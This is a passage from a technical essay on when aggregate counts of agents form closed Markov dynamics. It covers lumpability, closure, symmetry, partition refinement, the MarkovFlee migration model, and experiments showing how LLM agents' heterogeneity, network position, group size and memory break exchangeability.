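A chain can satisfy both the row and the column condition. The Oz weather chain does when its states are grouped into nice and bad. If a forecast starts from a nice day, the probability of rain is half the probability of bad weather.

The literature uses "exact" in two senses: Buchholz's, which concerns the column sums, and "without error". Michel and Siegle call a reduced model exact if it reproduces the probability of every micro-state at every step, using any within-block weights that achieve this. The agent with the hidden attitude, started with the one-to-three ratio, has an exact reduced model in their sense but fails Buchholz's condition, because the column sums over the B block are 5/9 for "committed" and 1 for "wavering". Neither sense means that the macro-variable is closed. For strong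 lumpability, Michel and Siegle use Buchholz's term "ordinary lumpability".

### Closure in terms of information and causes

Rosas and colleagues approach the same problem from prediction and intervention. They first group the histories of a process into *causal states*. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may happen next. For the agent that plans ahead, this holds whenever two histories end with the same plan, so the full process has two causal states, "plan A" and "plan B". The visible options on their own have only one causal state, because every record of coin flips gives the same forecast.

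They then define three ways in which a macro-variable can be self-contained:

- *Informational closure* means that knowing the full history of the micro-states does not improve forecasts of the macro-variable beyond what its own history allows.
- *Causal closure* compares two ways of sorting histories by what they imply for the macro-variable's future. One sorts the macro-variable's own histories, and the other sorts the histories of micro-states. The macro-variable is causally closed if the resulting groups match one to one.
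- *Computational closure* means that the causal state of the macro-variable can always be worked out from the causal state of the full process.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, although it seems to require less because it only compares the quality of two forecasts. Merging two histories with different implications for the future always loses some information about that future. So if the macro-variable's own record predicts as well as the full history does, it cannot have merged any such histories.

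They also prove that informational closure implies computational closure for any macro-variable computed from the present micro-state. The converse is false, as the planning agent shows. Its visible options have a single causal state, which is trivial to determine from the plan, so they are computationally closed. But they are not informationally closed, because someone who knows the plan can predict the next option perfectly, while past options don't help predict it.

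Closure is linked to lumpability through the causal states, which always form a Markov chain even if the original process is not Markov. An informationally closed macro-variable corresponds to a strongly lumpable grouping of these causal states, and a computationally closed one to a weakly lumpable grouping. Setting every agent's plan to A moves the system away from its stationary distribution. Rosas and colleagues conclude that informational and causal closure are more robust because such a departure can destroy computational closure but not either of them.

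Closure matters to anyone who plans to intervene. In the switching model, where each step moves one randomly chosen agent to the other option, an operator can set the number of users to 300 and predict what follows, whichever 300 agents they are. Rosas and colleagues make this point about the urn model on which the switching model is based. They add that such guarantees about interventions hold only if the micro-state is fully observed. If the micro-state omits something that affects the agents, such as the load on a server, causal closure supports predictions but doesn't guarantee the effects of interventions.

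Informational closure also differs from the row condition in that it lets the forecaster use the macro-variable's past values as well as its current one. Suppose that an agent follows a fixed rota of two steps on A, two on B, and so on. The current option does not determine the next one, so the option is not closed in the sense of Kemeny and Snell. But the current and previous options together determine the whole future, so the option is informationally closed. A dashboard that showed the last two options would give a macro-variable that is also closed in Kemeny and Snell's sense.

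For a stationary chain that can reach every state from every other and does not run in a fixed cycle, strong lumpability holds if the uncertainty about the macro-variable's next value, measured in bits, is the same given its present value as given the whole micro-state. Such a chain is weakly lumpable if knowing all past values as well as the present one does not reduce that uncertainty. For the planning agent, the uncertainty about the next option is one bit given the present option, still one bit given all past options too, and zero given the plan, so the chain is weakly but not strongly lumpable.

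The restriction to stationary chains is serious for populations of agents. In the cut network of three agents, every stationary distribution is a mixture of the two consensus states. The number of users never changes in either state, so a test based on stationary behaviour would detect no problem, even though the row condition fails. For a population on its way to consensus, the forecaster has to check the rows of the transition matrix directly, including those for micro-states that occur only at the start or after an intervention.

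## Finding a closed macro-variable by symmetry and refinement

With a hundred agents, there are too many micro-states to compare one by one. A forecaster can avoid most of this work by looking for agents that can be swapped without changing the system's dynamics, which requires listing only the agents. If there are few enough micro-states to list, an algorithm called *partition refinement* can start from a macro-variable that is not closed and add just enough detail to close it.

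### Agents that can trade places

In a population of copying agents, agent i copies agent j at the next step with probability ω(i, j). A permutation σ moves each agent i into the position of agent σ(i). It is a symmetry of the population, or an *automorphism*, if ω(σ(i), σ(j)) = ω(i, j) for every pair of agents. In the three-agent network with one link cut, swapping agents 2 and 3 is a symmetry, but swapping agents 1 and 2 is not.

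Each agent carries its option along when it moves, so a symmetry also turns one micro-state into another. Put two micro-states in the same block if some symmetry turns one into the other. Sven Banisch and Ricardo Lima proved in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* that this partition is always strongly lumpable. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that micro-state x becomes y when agent i copies agent j. Then σ(x) becomes σ(y) when σ(i) copies σ(j), and this draw is equally likely. Adding up all such draws gives P(σ(x), σ(y)) = P(x, y).
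2. A symmetry never moves a micro-state out of its block, so it only reorders the micro-states inside a block D.
3. The probability p(σ(x), D) is the sum of P(σ(x), z) over all z in D. By step 2, the same sum runs over σ(y) for all y in D, and by step 1 each term equals P(x, y). Therefore p(σ(x), D) = p(x, D), which is the condition for strong lumpability.

All the micro-states in a block have the same totals, because the number of agents using A doesn't change when agents trade places. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) makes this point before turning to networks that have no exact symmetry. A forecaster who tracks the blocks therefore always knows how many agents use A.

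*The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* states the theorem for any Markov chain whose transition probabilities stay the same under a group of permutations, so the agents need not copy one another. It adds that these symmetries can hold even when all the agents update at once. If a permutation swaps two AI agents, they must have the same response function, the same chances of meeting each other agent and the same access to shared files. A fixed order of turns breaks most symmetries, because swapping two agents changes which of them goes first.

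A symmetry of the network must also hold for the rest of the system before we can use it to group states. Yang and Fourneau (2026), in *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models*, study items that arrive in queues and leave in compatible pairs, as in kidney exchanges. They get closed blocks from the symmetries of the network of compatible types, provided the arrival probabilities and the matching rule respect those symmetries too. Likewise, two agents with identical links aren't interchangeable if one receives twice as many requests from outside.

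*The Probabilistic Structure* notes that any subgroup of the symmetries also gives a closed partition, though usually with more blocks. Using a subgroup is helpful for following one particular agent. If 100 agents can all trade places, the permutations that leave agent 7 where it is give 200 blocks, each specifying agent 7's option and the number of A users among the other 99.

Ward and López-García (2019), in *Exact analysis of summary statistics for continuous-time discrete-state Markov processes on networks*, prove that blocks built from symmetries satisfy the column condition as well as the row condition, so the partition is also exactly lumpable in Buchholz's sense. Suppose a deployer chooses at random which 30 of 100 exchangeable agents start with A. If 40 agents are using A at some later time, each of the 100 has a 40 per cent chance of being one of them.

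### One group, two groups and a ring

If all the agents are exchangeable and meet equally often, every permutation is a symmetry. Any two micro-states with the same number of A users then belong to the same block, so the number of A users is a closed macro-variable. For 100 two-state agents, this gives 101 macro-states. *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) proves the same result for continuous time in a few lines.

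Suppose the 100 agents are instead split into two communities of 50, and any two members of the same community are 100 times as likely to meet as two agents from different communities. Swapping agents within a community doesn't change the dynamics, so each block is defined by the number of users m in one community and l in the other. Each number can take 51 values, which makes 2,601 macro-states.

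The total k = m + l is generally not closed. Let γ be the probability of drawing a given ordered pair from within a community, and α the probability for a pair from different communities. Adding up the transition probabilities in *Markov Chain Aggregation* gives the probability that the total rises by one:

50k(γ + α) − γk² + 2ml(γ − α).

The last term depends on how the users are spread over the communities, and it disappears for every m and l only if γ = α. With 50 users, the probability that the total rises is 0.255 if each community has 25, but 0.005 if all 50 are in one community, because then the total can change only when agents from different communities meet.

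The difference persists for thousands of steps. *Markov Chain Aggregation* puts the mean time to consensus at 9,437 steps from the even split and 11,921 from the divided start, compared with 6,880 if all 100 agents mix equally. After about 5,000 steps, 40 per cent of runs from the even split have reached consensus, but only 20 per cent from the divided start. A dashboard would show "50 of 100" at the beginning of both. Each consensus still has probability 1/2 from either start, because the total is always as likely to rise as to fall.

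The same method works for more communities, but the number of blocks grows quickly as the communities get smaller:

| Which of 100 two-state agents can trade places | Macro-states |
|---|---|
| All of them | 101 |
| Members of the same community, two of 50 | 2,601 |
| Members of the same community, four of 25 | 456,976 |
| Members of the same community, ten of 10 | about 2.6 × 10^10 |
| All together, by rotating a ring | about 1.3 × 10^28 |
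| None | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

On the ring, each agent interacts only with its two neighbours. The agents are identical and their positions are equivalent, yet the number of users is not closed. In a ring of five with two users of A, the number rises with probability 1/5 if the users are adjacent and 2/5 if they are not, because separated users have more neighbours to convert. Rotating the ring can't turn one arrangement into the other. Symmetry makes the number of users closed only if any set of agents can trade places with any other set of the same size.

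Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, use symmetry to sort agents into types. Two agents have the same type if some relabelling of the game moves one into the other's role without changing the score of any combination of policies. All the agents on a ring would have the same type. Wang and Lawry also distinguish the symmetry of the game from the symmetry of the policies the agents end up with. Agents with interchangeable roles may still behave differently, so an organisation chart that gives all agents the same role doesn't show that they are exchangeable. The forecaster has to compare their response functions.

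### What memory costs

If exchangeable agents have more than two states, the closed macro-variable is a *count vector*, which lists how many agents are in each state. The number of possible count vectors for N agents with S states is the number of ways to put N balls into S bins. Tribastone and Vandin (2018), in *Speeding Up Stochastic and Deterministic Simulation by Aggregation*, give the formula for jobs in a network of queues, and for agents it is the binomial coefficient

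C(N + S − 1, S − 1).

For 100 agents, the sizes are:

| Contents of an agent's state | States per agent | Joint states | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current option, two available | 2 | about 10^30 | 101 |
| Current option, three available | 3 | about 5 × 10^47 | 5,151 |
| Current option, four available | 4 | about 2 × 10^60 | 176,851 |
| Last three options seen | 8 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 2.6 × 10^10 |
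| Five rounds of two binary choices | 1,024 | about 10^301 | about 10^145 |

An ordinary computer can handle a chain with 176,851 states, especially if only one agent changes at a time. The last row describes agents like those in the naming game once their five-meeting memories are full. The agents are still exchangeable and the count vector is still closed, but it has about 10^145 possible values. The share of agents using A has far fewer values, but it leaves out the agents' memories and is generally not closed.

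Symmetry can't do much better than this. A hundred agents have 100! permutations, about 10^158, so no block can contain more micro-states than that, and the 10^301 micro-states must form at least 10^143 blocks. For agents whose contexts can hold a million tokens, the number of micro-states has about 500 million digits, and symmetry removes at most 158 of them. Symmetry therefore gives an exact macro-description of identical agents with long contexts, but it is too large to use.

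The number of count vectors grows much faster with each agent's memory than with the number of agents. With four states per agent, going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises the number of count vectors roughly a millionfold, to about 1.7 × 10^11. Keeping 100 agents but going from four states to 1,024 multiplies the number by about 10^140. A designer who wants a predictable population therefore gains far more by limiting what each agent carries from one step to the next than by limiting the number of agents.

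### Closed macro-variables that symmetry misses

Symmetry is sufficient for strong lumpability but not necessary. Tribastone and Vandin give the example of a device that can break down in two ways, one more likely than the other. If both kinds of repair take equally long on average, "broken" is a closed block, since the chance of returning to work is the same whichever fault occurred. But no symmetry swaps the two faults, because they occur at different rates.

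Permutations of agents can also miss other symmetries. In the copying model, for example, exchanging the labels A and B throughout the population changes no transition probability, and the minority's size also relies on this symmetry to have closed dynamics. Banisch and Lima point out that their partition is therefore not always the coarsest one, since it uses only permutations of agents.

Partition refinement finds a closed macro-variable by testing the transition probabilities directly. It starts by grouping micro-states into blocks according to the macro-variable the forecaster wants to watch. If two micro-states in the same block have different total probabilities of moving into some block, it separates them. It repeats the test with the new blocks until none needs splitting.

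Consider an agent that uses option A or B and remembers whether anyone has complained about B. It has five states, and a deployer wants to track only whether it uses A.

| Now | A next | B, new next | B, settled next | B, user complaint next | B, agent complaint next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, new | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B, settled | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
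| B, user complaint | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B, agent complaint | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The starting blocks are {A} and the set of four B states. The two complaint states each move to A with probability 1/2, while "new" and "settled" cannot reach A in one step. The B block therefore splits into {new, settled} and {user complaint, agent complaint}.

The next round of refinement separates "new" from "settled", because "new" moves into the complaint block with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and "settled" does so with probability 1/4. The first round left them together because they differ only in how soon a complaint is likely to arrive. The two complaint states stay together because each moves to A with probability 1/2, moves to "settled" with probability 1/4, and stays in the complaint block with probability 1/4. A third round splits nothing further.

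The result has four blocks. To forecast the use of A, the deployer must know whether an agent is new to B, is settled or has received a complaint, but not who complained. We could not have found this grouping by symmetry, because settled agents receive complaints only from users, so swapping the two complaint states would change the transition probabilities.

The algorithm always finds the coarsest closed partition that determines the value of the chosen macro-variable. To see why, take any closed partition that determines it, and two micro-states x and y in the same block. The algorithm starts with blocks that are unions of this partition's blocks. Since x and y have the same total probability of moving into each block of the closed partition, they also have the same total probability of moving into any union of those blocks. The first round therefore can't separate x from y, so the algorithm's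 blocks are still unions of the closed partition's blocks, and the same argument applies to every later round.

For the two communities of 50, refinement can start from the 2,601 pairs (m, l), grouped by their total k, rather than from 2^100 micro-states. The probability that the total rises depends only on k and the product ml. Together these determine the two numbers, but not which community has which, so the first round separates all pairs except mirror images such as (30, 20) and (20, 30). Mirror images never split, because the two communities are the same size and can be swapped as a whole. The coarsest closed refinement of the total therefore has 1,326 blocks.

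### How far refinement can go

For a chain with n states and m possible transitions, the best algorithms take time proportional to m log n, plus the time needed to read in the states. *Simple O(m log n) time Markov chain lumping* (Valmari and Franceschinis, 2010) achieves this with a simpler method than the one Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders published in 2003. Both methods save time when a block D that has already been used to test the others splits in two. Micro-states that agree on their probability of moving into D and into one half must also agree on the other half, so the algorithm needs to test with only the smaller half. Each time a state is part of such a test again, its block is at most half as large as before, so this can happen only about log₂ n times.

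The shortcut is valid only if the algorithm has already tested the whole of D. Valmari and Franceschinis found that the 2003 description left out this condition, so programs that followed that description sometimes gave wrong partitions.

*Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) gives a general algorithm that has the same running time and also handles other kinds of systems. A much faster refinement algorithm may not exist. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that for bisimulation, the counterpart of lumping in systems without probabilities, any refinement algorithm needs on the order of (n + m) log n steps in the worst case.

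Refinement shrinks some chains far more than others. On a laptop, Valmari and Franceschinis reduced a highly symmetric chain with 2.7 million states and 35 million transitions to 272 states in about 14 minutes. A random graph with 30,000 states and a million transitions shrank only to 29,982 states. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) reports a similar contrast for PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models. PRISM's built-in reduction removed 96 per cent of the states on average in models of a leader election and 1 per cent in models of oscillators.

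Ward and López-García note that even a fast algorithm is limited by the exponential growth in the number of states. Twenty two-state agents that update one at a time have about a million micro-states and up to 22 million transitions, within the range that Valmari and Franceschinis tested. Thirty agents have a billion micro-states. For larger populations, the forecaster needs to use symmetry first to write down a smaller chain, and can then apply refinement to it.

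If an experimenter estimates each response probability from 200 queries, the estimates for two agents with identical response functions will usually differ slightly. A test for exact equality would treat these differences as real and could split the partition almost down to single micro-states. The forecaster can avoid this by giving agents known to be identical the same pooled estimate. Another option is to treat estimates within some tolerance as equal, but the resulting macro-variable is then only approximately closed.

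### A migration simulation reduced to head counts

Flee is an agent-based simulation of people who flee a conflict, in which each agent moves between towns and camps. Geiger, Jahani and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Aggregation for Speeding Up Agent-Based Movement Simulations*, replaced it with a Markov chain called MarkovFlee that records only the number of people at each location. They proved that these numbers are closed under two assumptions:

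- Given the current state, the agents choose their next locations independently of one another.
- All agents have the same movement probabilities, which depend only on where the agent is and how many agents are at each location.

The second assumption still allows agents to influence one another through the head counts. For example, a camp could become less attractive once it is 90 per cent full.

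MarkovFlee simulates the number of agents at each location without listing its macro-states. The South Sudan simulation ends with 433,000 agents at 51 locations, which allows about 10^217 count vectors, far too many for a transition matrix. MarkovFlee instead makes one random draw per location to decide how many people go to each destination, so the computation per step hardly depends on the number of agents. This is much less work than simulating every agent because there are thousands of agents per location. With 100 agents spread over 1,024 memory states, most states would be empty, and simulating the counts would take almost as much computation as simulating the agents.

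Flee violates the second assumption because its agents can be partway along a road at the end of a step, so two agents with the same destination may arrive at different times. Geiger and colleagues made every journey end at a location instead. They compared Flee and MarkovFlee with United Nations figures for camp populations in four conflicts. The error is the sum of the absolute errors for all camps, divided by the total camp population and averaged over time. The MarkovFlee figures are for a version in which the probability of leaving an ordinary town is 0.5 instead of 0.3.

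| Conflict | Flee: time | MarkovFlee: time | Flee: error | MarkovFlee: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 1,954 s | 55 s | 0.461 | 0.460 |
| Central African Republic | 3,189 s | 538 s | 0.387 | 0.390 |
| Burundi | 351 s | 897 s | 0.646 | 0.698 |
| Mali | 310 s | 10 s | 0.412 | 0.404 |

MarkovFlee was between 6 and 36 times as fast in three conflicts, with almost the same error. It was slower in Burundi, where the locations are close together and an agent can pass through several in a day. This means the program has to recompute the probabilities of many possible routes whenever a camp fills up. Adjusting the probability of leaving mattered most in Mali, where the error was 0.480 with the original value.

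These errors measure how well each model matches the real conflicts, and both models' errors are large. They are a weaker measure of how closely MarkovFlee reproduces Flee, since two models can have the same average error and still make different forecasts. In a synthetic test with many agents, the two models differed visibly at the camps. Flee moves people one at a time and updates a camp's attractiveness after each arrival, whereas MarkovFlee moves everyone at once, so its camps repeatedly exceeded their capacity and then slowly emptied.

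A newer version of Flee also accounts for how far each agent has recently travelled. It had a smaller error than MarkovFlee in every conflict except South Sudan, with errors of 0.528 in Burundi and 0.358 in Mali. Agents at the same location can have different travel histories, so head counts by location are no longer closed under the newer rules. Geiger and colleagues expect that a few fixed types of agent, such as people on foot and people in cars, would be easier to accommodate, because each type could be counted separately at every location.

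## Where the symmetry conditions fail for learned agents

Geiger and colleagues could tell from Flee's code that travel histories would prevent their head counts from having closed dynamics. Nobody writes a trained model's response function by hand, so a forecaster has to test whether the agents are exchangeable, and in published experiments they often aren't. The table lists six assumptions that hand-written agent models usually make, how learned agents break them, and what a forecaster can record besides each option's user count to compensate.

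| Assumption | What learned agents do instead | What to add to the macro-variable |
|---|---|---|
| All agents follow the same rule | Different models and personas respond differently | A separate count for each type of agent |
| All positions are equivalent | The response changes with the number of contacts, and contacts come and go | A separate count for each number of contacts, or the state of each link |
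| Agents respond only to the total | They respond to the list they see, including its length | The group's size, and what each agent sees |
| Memory is short | Notes and past exchanges affect later choices | A count for each memory state |
| Rules stay fixed | Training, rewards and model updates change them | The model version, or what the agent has learned |
| Errors are independent | Copies of one model fail on the same tasks | The task or other input that the agents share |

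### Agents that follow different rules

Suppose half of a large population adopts option A with probability 0.5 per step, the other half with probability 0.1, and no agent goes back. At the first step, 30 per cent adopt. A forecaster who takes 0.3 as everyone's rate will expect a share of 1 − 0.7^t after t steps, but the true share is 1 − (0.5^t + 0.9^t)/2.

| Steps | Single-rate forecast | True share |
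|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99% | 94% |

The forecast is too high because the fast agents adopt first. After five steps, 95 per cent of the agents that have not adopted are slow ones, and the average adoption rate among all those yet to adopt has dropped from 0.3 to 0.12.

The row condition already fails for two agents, one slow and one fast. Once one has adopted, the other adopts at the next step with probability 0.1 if it is the slow agent and 0.5 if it is the fast one. Everyone eventually adopts under either model, so the error is mainly in the timing. The single-rate model reaches 99 per cent adoption after 13 steps, while the real population takes 38.

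If adopters are counted separately in each half, the two counts together have closed dynamics, because agents within a half are exchangeable. For 100 agents this takes 2,601 macro-states, the same number as for two communities of 50. The forecaster must know which half each agent belongs to. This is easy if the halves run on different models and hard if the difference comes from something nobody recorded.

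Real models differ at least this much. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models label short texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal. They then showed each model a dissenting label and explanation from a peer and asked it to decide again. They repeated each round ten times to measure how much the probability of the peer's label rose. On the sarcasm task, the average rise was 0.89 for Gemma 27B and 0.28 for GPT-OSS 20B. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this difference, because Gemma gave nearly every text the same label in all ten repetitions before it saw a peer's answer.

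An agent's susceptibility also depends on which model its peer runs. Llama 70B was 13 to 27 per cent more susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself, while GPT-OSS was 17 to 79 per cent less susceptible. These results imply that a mixed population needs one measured response per pairing of models, rather than one per model as Baumann and Starnini suggest. The number of A users would then have to be split by model, because agents running different models switch opinions at different rates and because the effect of an argument for A depends on which model wrote it. This split is enough provided that agents running the same model are otherwise alike.

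Agents that run on the same model may not be interchangeable. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which fifty agents ran on one model and communicated freely. Each had a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers also copied agents and swapped either the persona or the memory between the copies. Across twenty pairs, each kind of swap moved the recipient's score on a set of personality tests about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's. All twenty pairs involved the same strongly authoritarian agent, so the effect could be smaller between more ordinary personas.

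A persona that never changes can serve as a type, like the fast and slow adopters. But if fifty agents each have a different persona, there are fifty types with one agent each, and counting by type doesn't reduce the number of states. To reduce it, the forecaster has to group similar personas, and the resulting description is exact only if the personas in each group respond identically.

### Agents in different positions

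Agents with the same model, prompt and persona can still respond differently because of their positions in a network. Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 identical agents running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. A few randomly chosen agents shared a post at the start. Each time more of an agent's contacts had shared it, the researchers told the agent that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post and asked whether it would share too. Sharing was permanent. The agents had no memory, so they did not know whether they had declined before.

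Baumann and Starnini used four political posts and three kinds of network. Two were random networks, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but the largest hub had 155. For each post, they measured the probability of sharing at 147 values of k and every possible m. At 200 queries per point, this took about two million queries per post.

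An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shares it with probability at most 0.01. If it sees 20 of 100 contacts share, which is the same fraction, the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts have an even chance of sharing when about 0.3 of their contacts share, but for agents with 152 contacts the fraction is about 0.1. The total number of sharers therefore does not have closed dynamics, because how it changes next depends on how many contacts the agents around those sharers have.

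To measure the error from ignoring this, Baumann and Starnini replaced the language model with random draws from a measured response and ran the cascades again. One version used a single curve for all agents, averaged over the distinct numbers of contacts in the network. On the networks with hubs, its forecast of the final share of sharers was off by 17 to 38 percentage points, averaged over different numbers of initial sharers. Agents with ten or more contacts make up only 11 per cent of these networks but account for 94 per cent of the averaged curve, so the curve greatly overstates a typical agent's willingness to share. It predicts that a tiny number of initial sharers can start a cascade through the whole network, but the actual cascades needed 4 to 13 per cent of agents to share initially.

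The averaged curve can also underestimate sharing. An agent with three contacts, one of whom has shared a post in favour of gun rights, shares it with probability 0.82, but the averaged curve gives 0.45. On the sparsest network, where most agents have few contacts, this post could spread from under 2 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent, and the averaged curve did not predict this cascade at all.

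Giving every agent the response of one large group did no better in nearly all cases. When the researchers used the response of an agent with 155 contacts and applied it to the fraction that had shared, every cascade took off from the smallest start they tried. When they applied it to the number that had shared, cascades hardly spread at all.

When the response was measured separately for each number of contacts, the simulated cascades closely matched those of the language-model agents, including the point at which they took off. But a post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, and one about limiting migration did too, to a lesser extent. On the two random networks, the cascades of the police post were closer to the averaged forecast. Baumann and Starnini expected the general agreement, because their agents are given only the post, m and k, and the measurement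 covers all three. The result shows that a forecast can succeed when the measurement includes everything the agents respond to. We can infer little from it about agents that have memories or longer personas, or that see what their contacts wrote.

Multiplying the averaged forecast by a correction for the shape of the network can't replace these measurements. Baumann and Starnini started from a network in which every agent had seven contacts, where averaging causes no error, and moved links until some agents had many more than others. The average error rose to between 17 and 30 percentage points. But errors on the same network still differed by a factor of about two, even between posts whose responses depended about equally strongly on the number of contacts.

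The repair is to count the sharers separately for each number of contacts. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, do this for a network of 100 agents that answer questions from documents spread among them. They group the agents by how many others each one listens to, and track the shares of each group that are truthful, hallucinating or undecided. An earlier version of their model assumed that these shares were the same in every group. The separation is useful because the number of agents with correct documents does not by itself determine the outcome. In their experiments, the final share of truthful agents was higher when the influential agents held the correct documents.

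Counting agents by their number of contacts is exact only in special networks. It fails on the ring, for example, where every agent has two contacts. It works well for Baumann and Starnini because links in their networks are close to random, so agents with equally many contacts have similar surroundings on average. In an organisation where teams mostly talk among themselves, the forecaster would need to count by team as well. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) found that when each community has its own feed, a model of one average agent has an error that adding agents does not remove, but tracking each community separately corrects it.

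Positions can also change while the agents run. In all ten of Alisch and colleagues' runs, nearly all the agents were in contact in the first hours, but after 65 hours only a few lasting pairs remained. The researchers classify each pair by whether it has never talked, has been talking for less than seven hours, has been talking for longer, or has stopped. A pair that has been talking for less than seven hours stops with probability 0.57 per hour. A pair that has been talking for longer continues with probability 0.81, and a pair that has stopped resumes with probability 0.014.

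The number of pairs in contact does not have closed dynamics, because new pairs and old ones break up at different rates. Separating pairs with less than seven hours of contact from the rest removes much of the difference but not all, because a pair's chance of staying in contact rises with every hour before that point. Some pairs are also more likely to form than others. The same pairs formed in five or more of the ten runs 2.7 times as often as expected from the agents' general sociability. Alisch and colleagues could establish this only for their main combination of model and personas. They expect agents with a shared task to keep more of their contacts.

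### The same majority in a larger group

When every agent sees all the others, positions are equivalent, but a larger group gives each agent a longer list to read. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia showed agents such lists and fitted the probability of supporting option A with

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

Here m is the share of A minus the share of B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. The formula fitted nine of the ten models they tested, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo.

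A group needs β above 1 to reach any lasting agreement. Near an even split, tanh(βm) is about βm, so agents that see a majority of m give answers that average about βm. If β is less than 1, the majority shrinks as the agents update, and the group keeps returning to an even split. If β is greater than 1, the majority grows until m equals tanh(βm).

The growth can stop short of unanimity. In a unanimous group, each agent would still dissent with probability about e^(−2β), so a round of N updates produces about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number drops below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues give for full consensus within a reasonable time. For a group of 1,000, the threshold is about 3.5.

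For most models, β fell as the group grew. It dropped below the threshold for full consensus at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

Itkin repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models, some of them newer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline and followed the majority almost perfectly at every group size. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. β declined for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, and Itkin estimates their critical group sizes at roughly 900, 1,600 and 1,600, respectively.

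These sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Itkin's limit is the size at which β falls to 1. DeepSeek never loses consensus by that definition, but ½ ln N exceeds its β of 1.9 once a group has more than about 45 agents. By De Marzo and colleagues' formulas, a larger DeepSeek group would settle with about 97 per cent of its agents on one side and would hardly ever be unanimous. A deployer should use the threshold β = 1 to predict whether most agents will agree, and β = ½ ln N to predict whether all of them will.

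When Itkin gave GPT-4o the total for each opinion along with the list, the decline disappeared. This suggests that the decline came from errors in counting a long list rather than from a weaker tendency to follow large majorities. But stating the totals does not always remove the effect of size. Baumann and Starnini's prompt stated both m and k, but Mistral's response still changed with the number of contacts.

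If the group's size is fixed and everyone sees everyone, the number of A users still has closed dynamics when β falls, because the same response applies to all the agents. But a deployer who measures the response in a group of 20 can't use it to forecast a group of 1,000. If agents join or leave during the run, the macro-variable has to include the group's current size, and the forecaster needs a measured response for each size that may occur.

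### Agents that remember

Flint and colleagues' naming game has a limit of five remembered meetings because the experimenters set one. In other systems the influence of the past has to be measured. Itkin gave DeepSeek a controlled history of interactions and asked for its updated attitude on a numerical scale. He then fitted the change in attitude with

a_next − a ≈ K(0)(p_now − a) + K(1)(p_1 − a) + K(2)(p_2 − a) + …,

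where a is the agent's present attitude, p_now is the attitude expressed by its current partner, and p_1, p_2 and so on are those of earlier partners, the latest first. The weight of the current interaction, K(0), was 0.27. The tail of past interactions was worth 47 per cent of this, and it was gone after a few steps.

Two agents with an attitude of 0 can respond differently to a partner at 1, depending on their earlier partners. An agent's attitude rises by 0.27 if those partners were all at 0, and by about 0.27 × 1.47 = 0.40 if they were all at 1. A count by attitude alone would put both agents in the same group. To close the description, the forecaster has to count agents by attitude and recent partners together, much as Flint and colleagues track the share of agents in each memory state. Because the tail is short, a few past interactions are enough, but the number of count vectors still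 grows quickly with each one.

Itkin's result comes from one model and a history the experimenter wrote into the prompt. Agents that keep their own notes can carry information for much longer. When Alisch and colleagues swapped two agents' memories and conversations and restarted the run, each behaved like the other from its next turn on. A note written on the first day can still affect what the agent does on the third, as long as the agent keeps it and reads it, so no fixed number of recent interactions is enough to describe such an agent.

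Identical agents also come to differ through their memories. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), all the agents run on the same model and start with empty memories. They move around, talk to whoever is nearby, and learn whether a bar is comfortable only when they are in it. Any individuality they develop comes from their different memories and encounters. As in the naming game, such agents are still exchangeable and the counts of agents in each memory state have closed dynamics, but the number of users generally doesn't.

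Even a little memory can change a forecast of repeated decisions. Suppose an agent has three chances to share a post and shares with probability 0.5 each time. If the decisions are independent, as in Baumann and Starnini's experiment, it shares at least once with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If it remembers its first answer and always repeats it, the probability is 0.5. The two agents behave identically at their first decision, so an experimenter has to query the agent again with its earlier refusal in the prompt to tell them apart. The macro-variable also has to count agents that have refused separately from agents that have not yet had to decide.

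### Rules that change during the run

A learning agent's response function can change after the experimenter measures it. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually specialise without being assigned roles. Their collective performance improved with experience on several kinds of task, including finance and chip design. An agent's next action in such a market can depend on its money and its role, so a count of how many agents are acting now omits much of the information needed to predict what they will do next.

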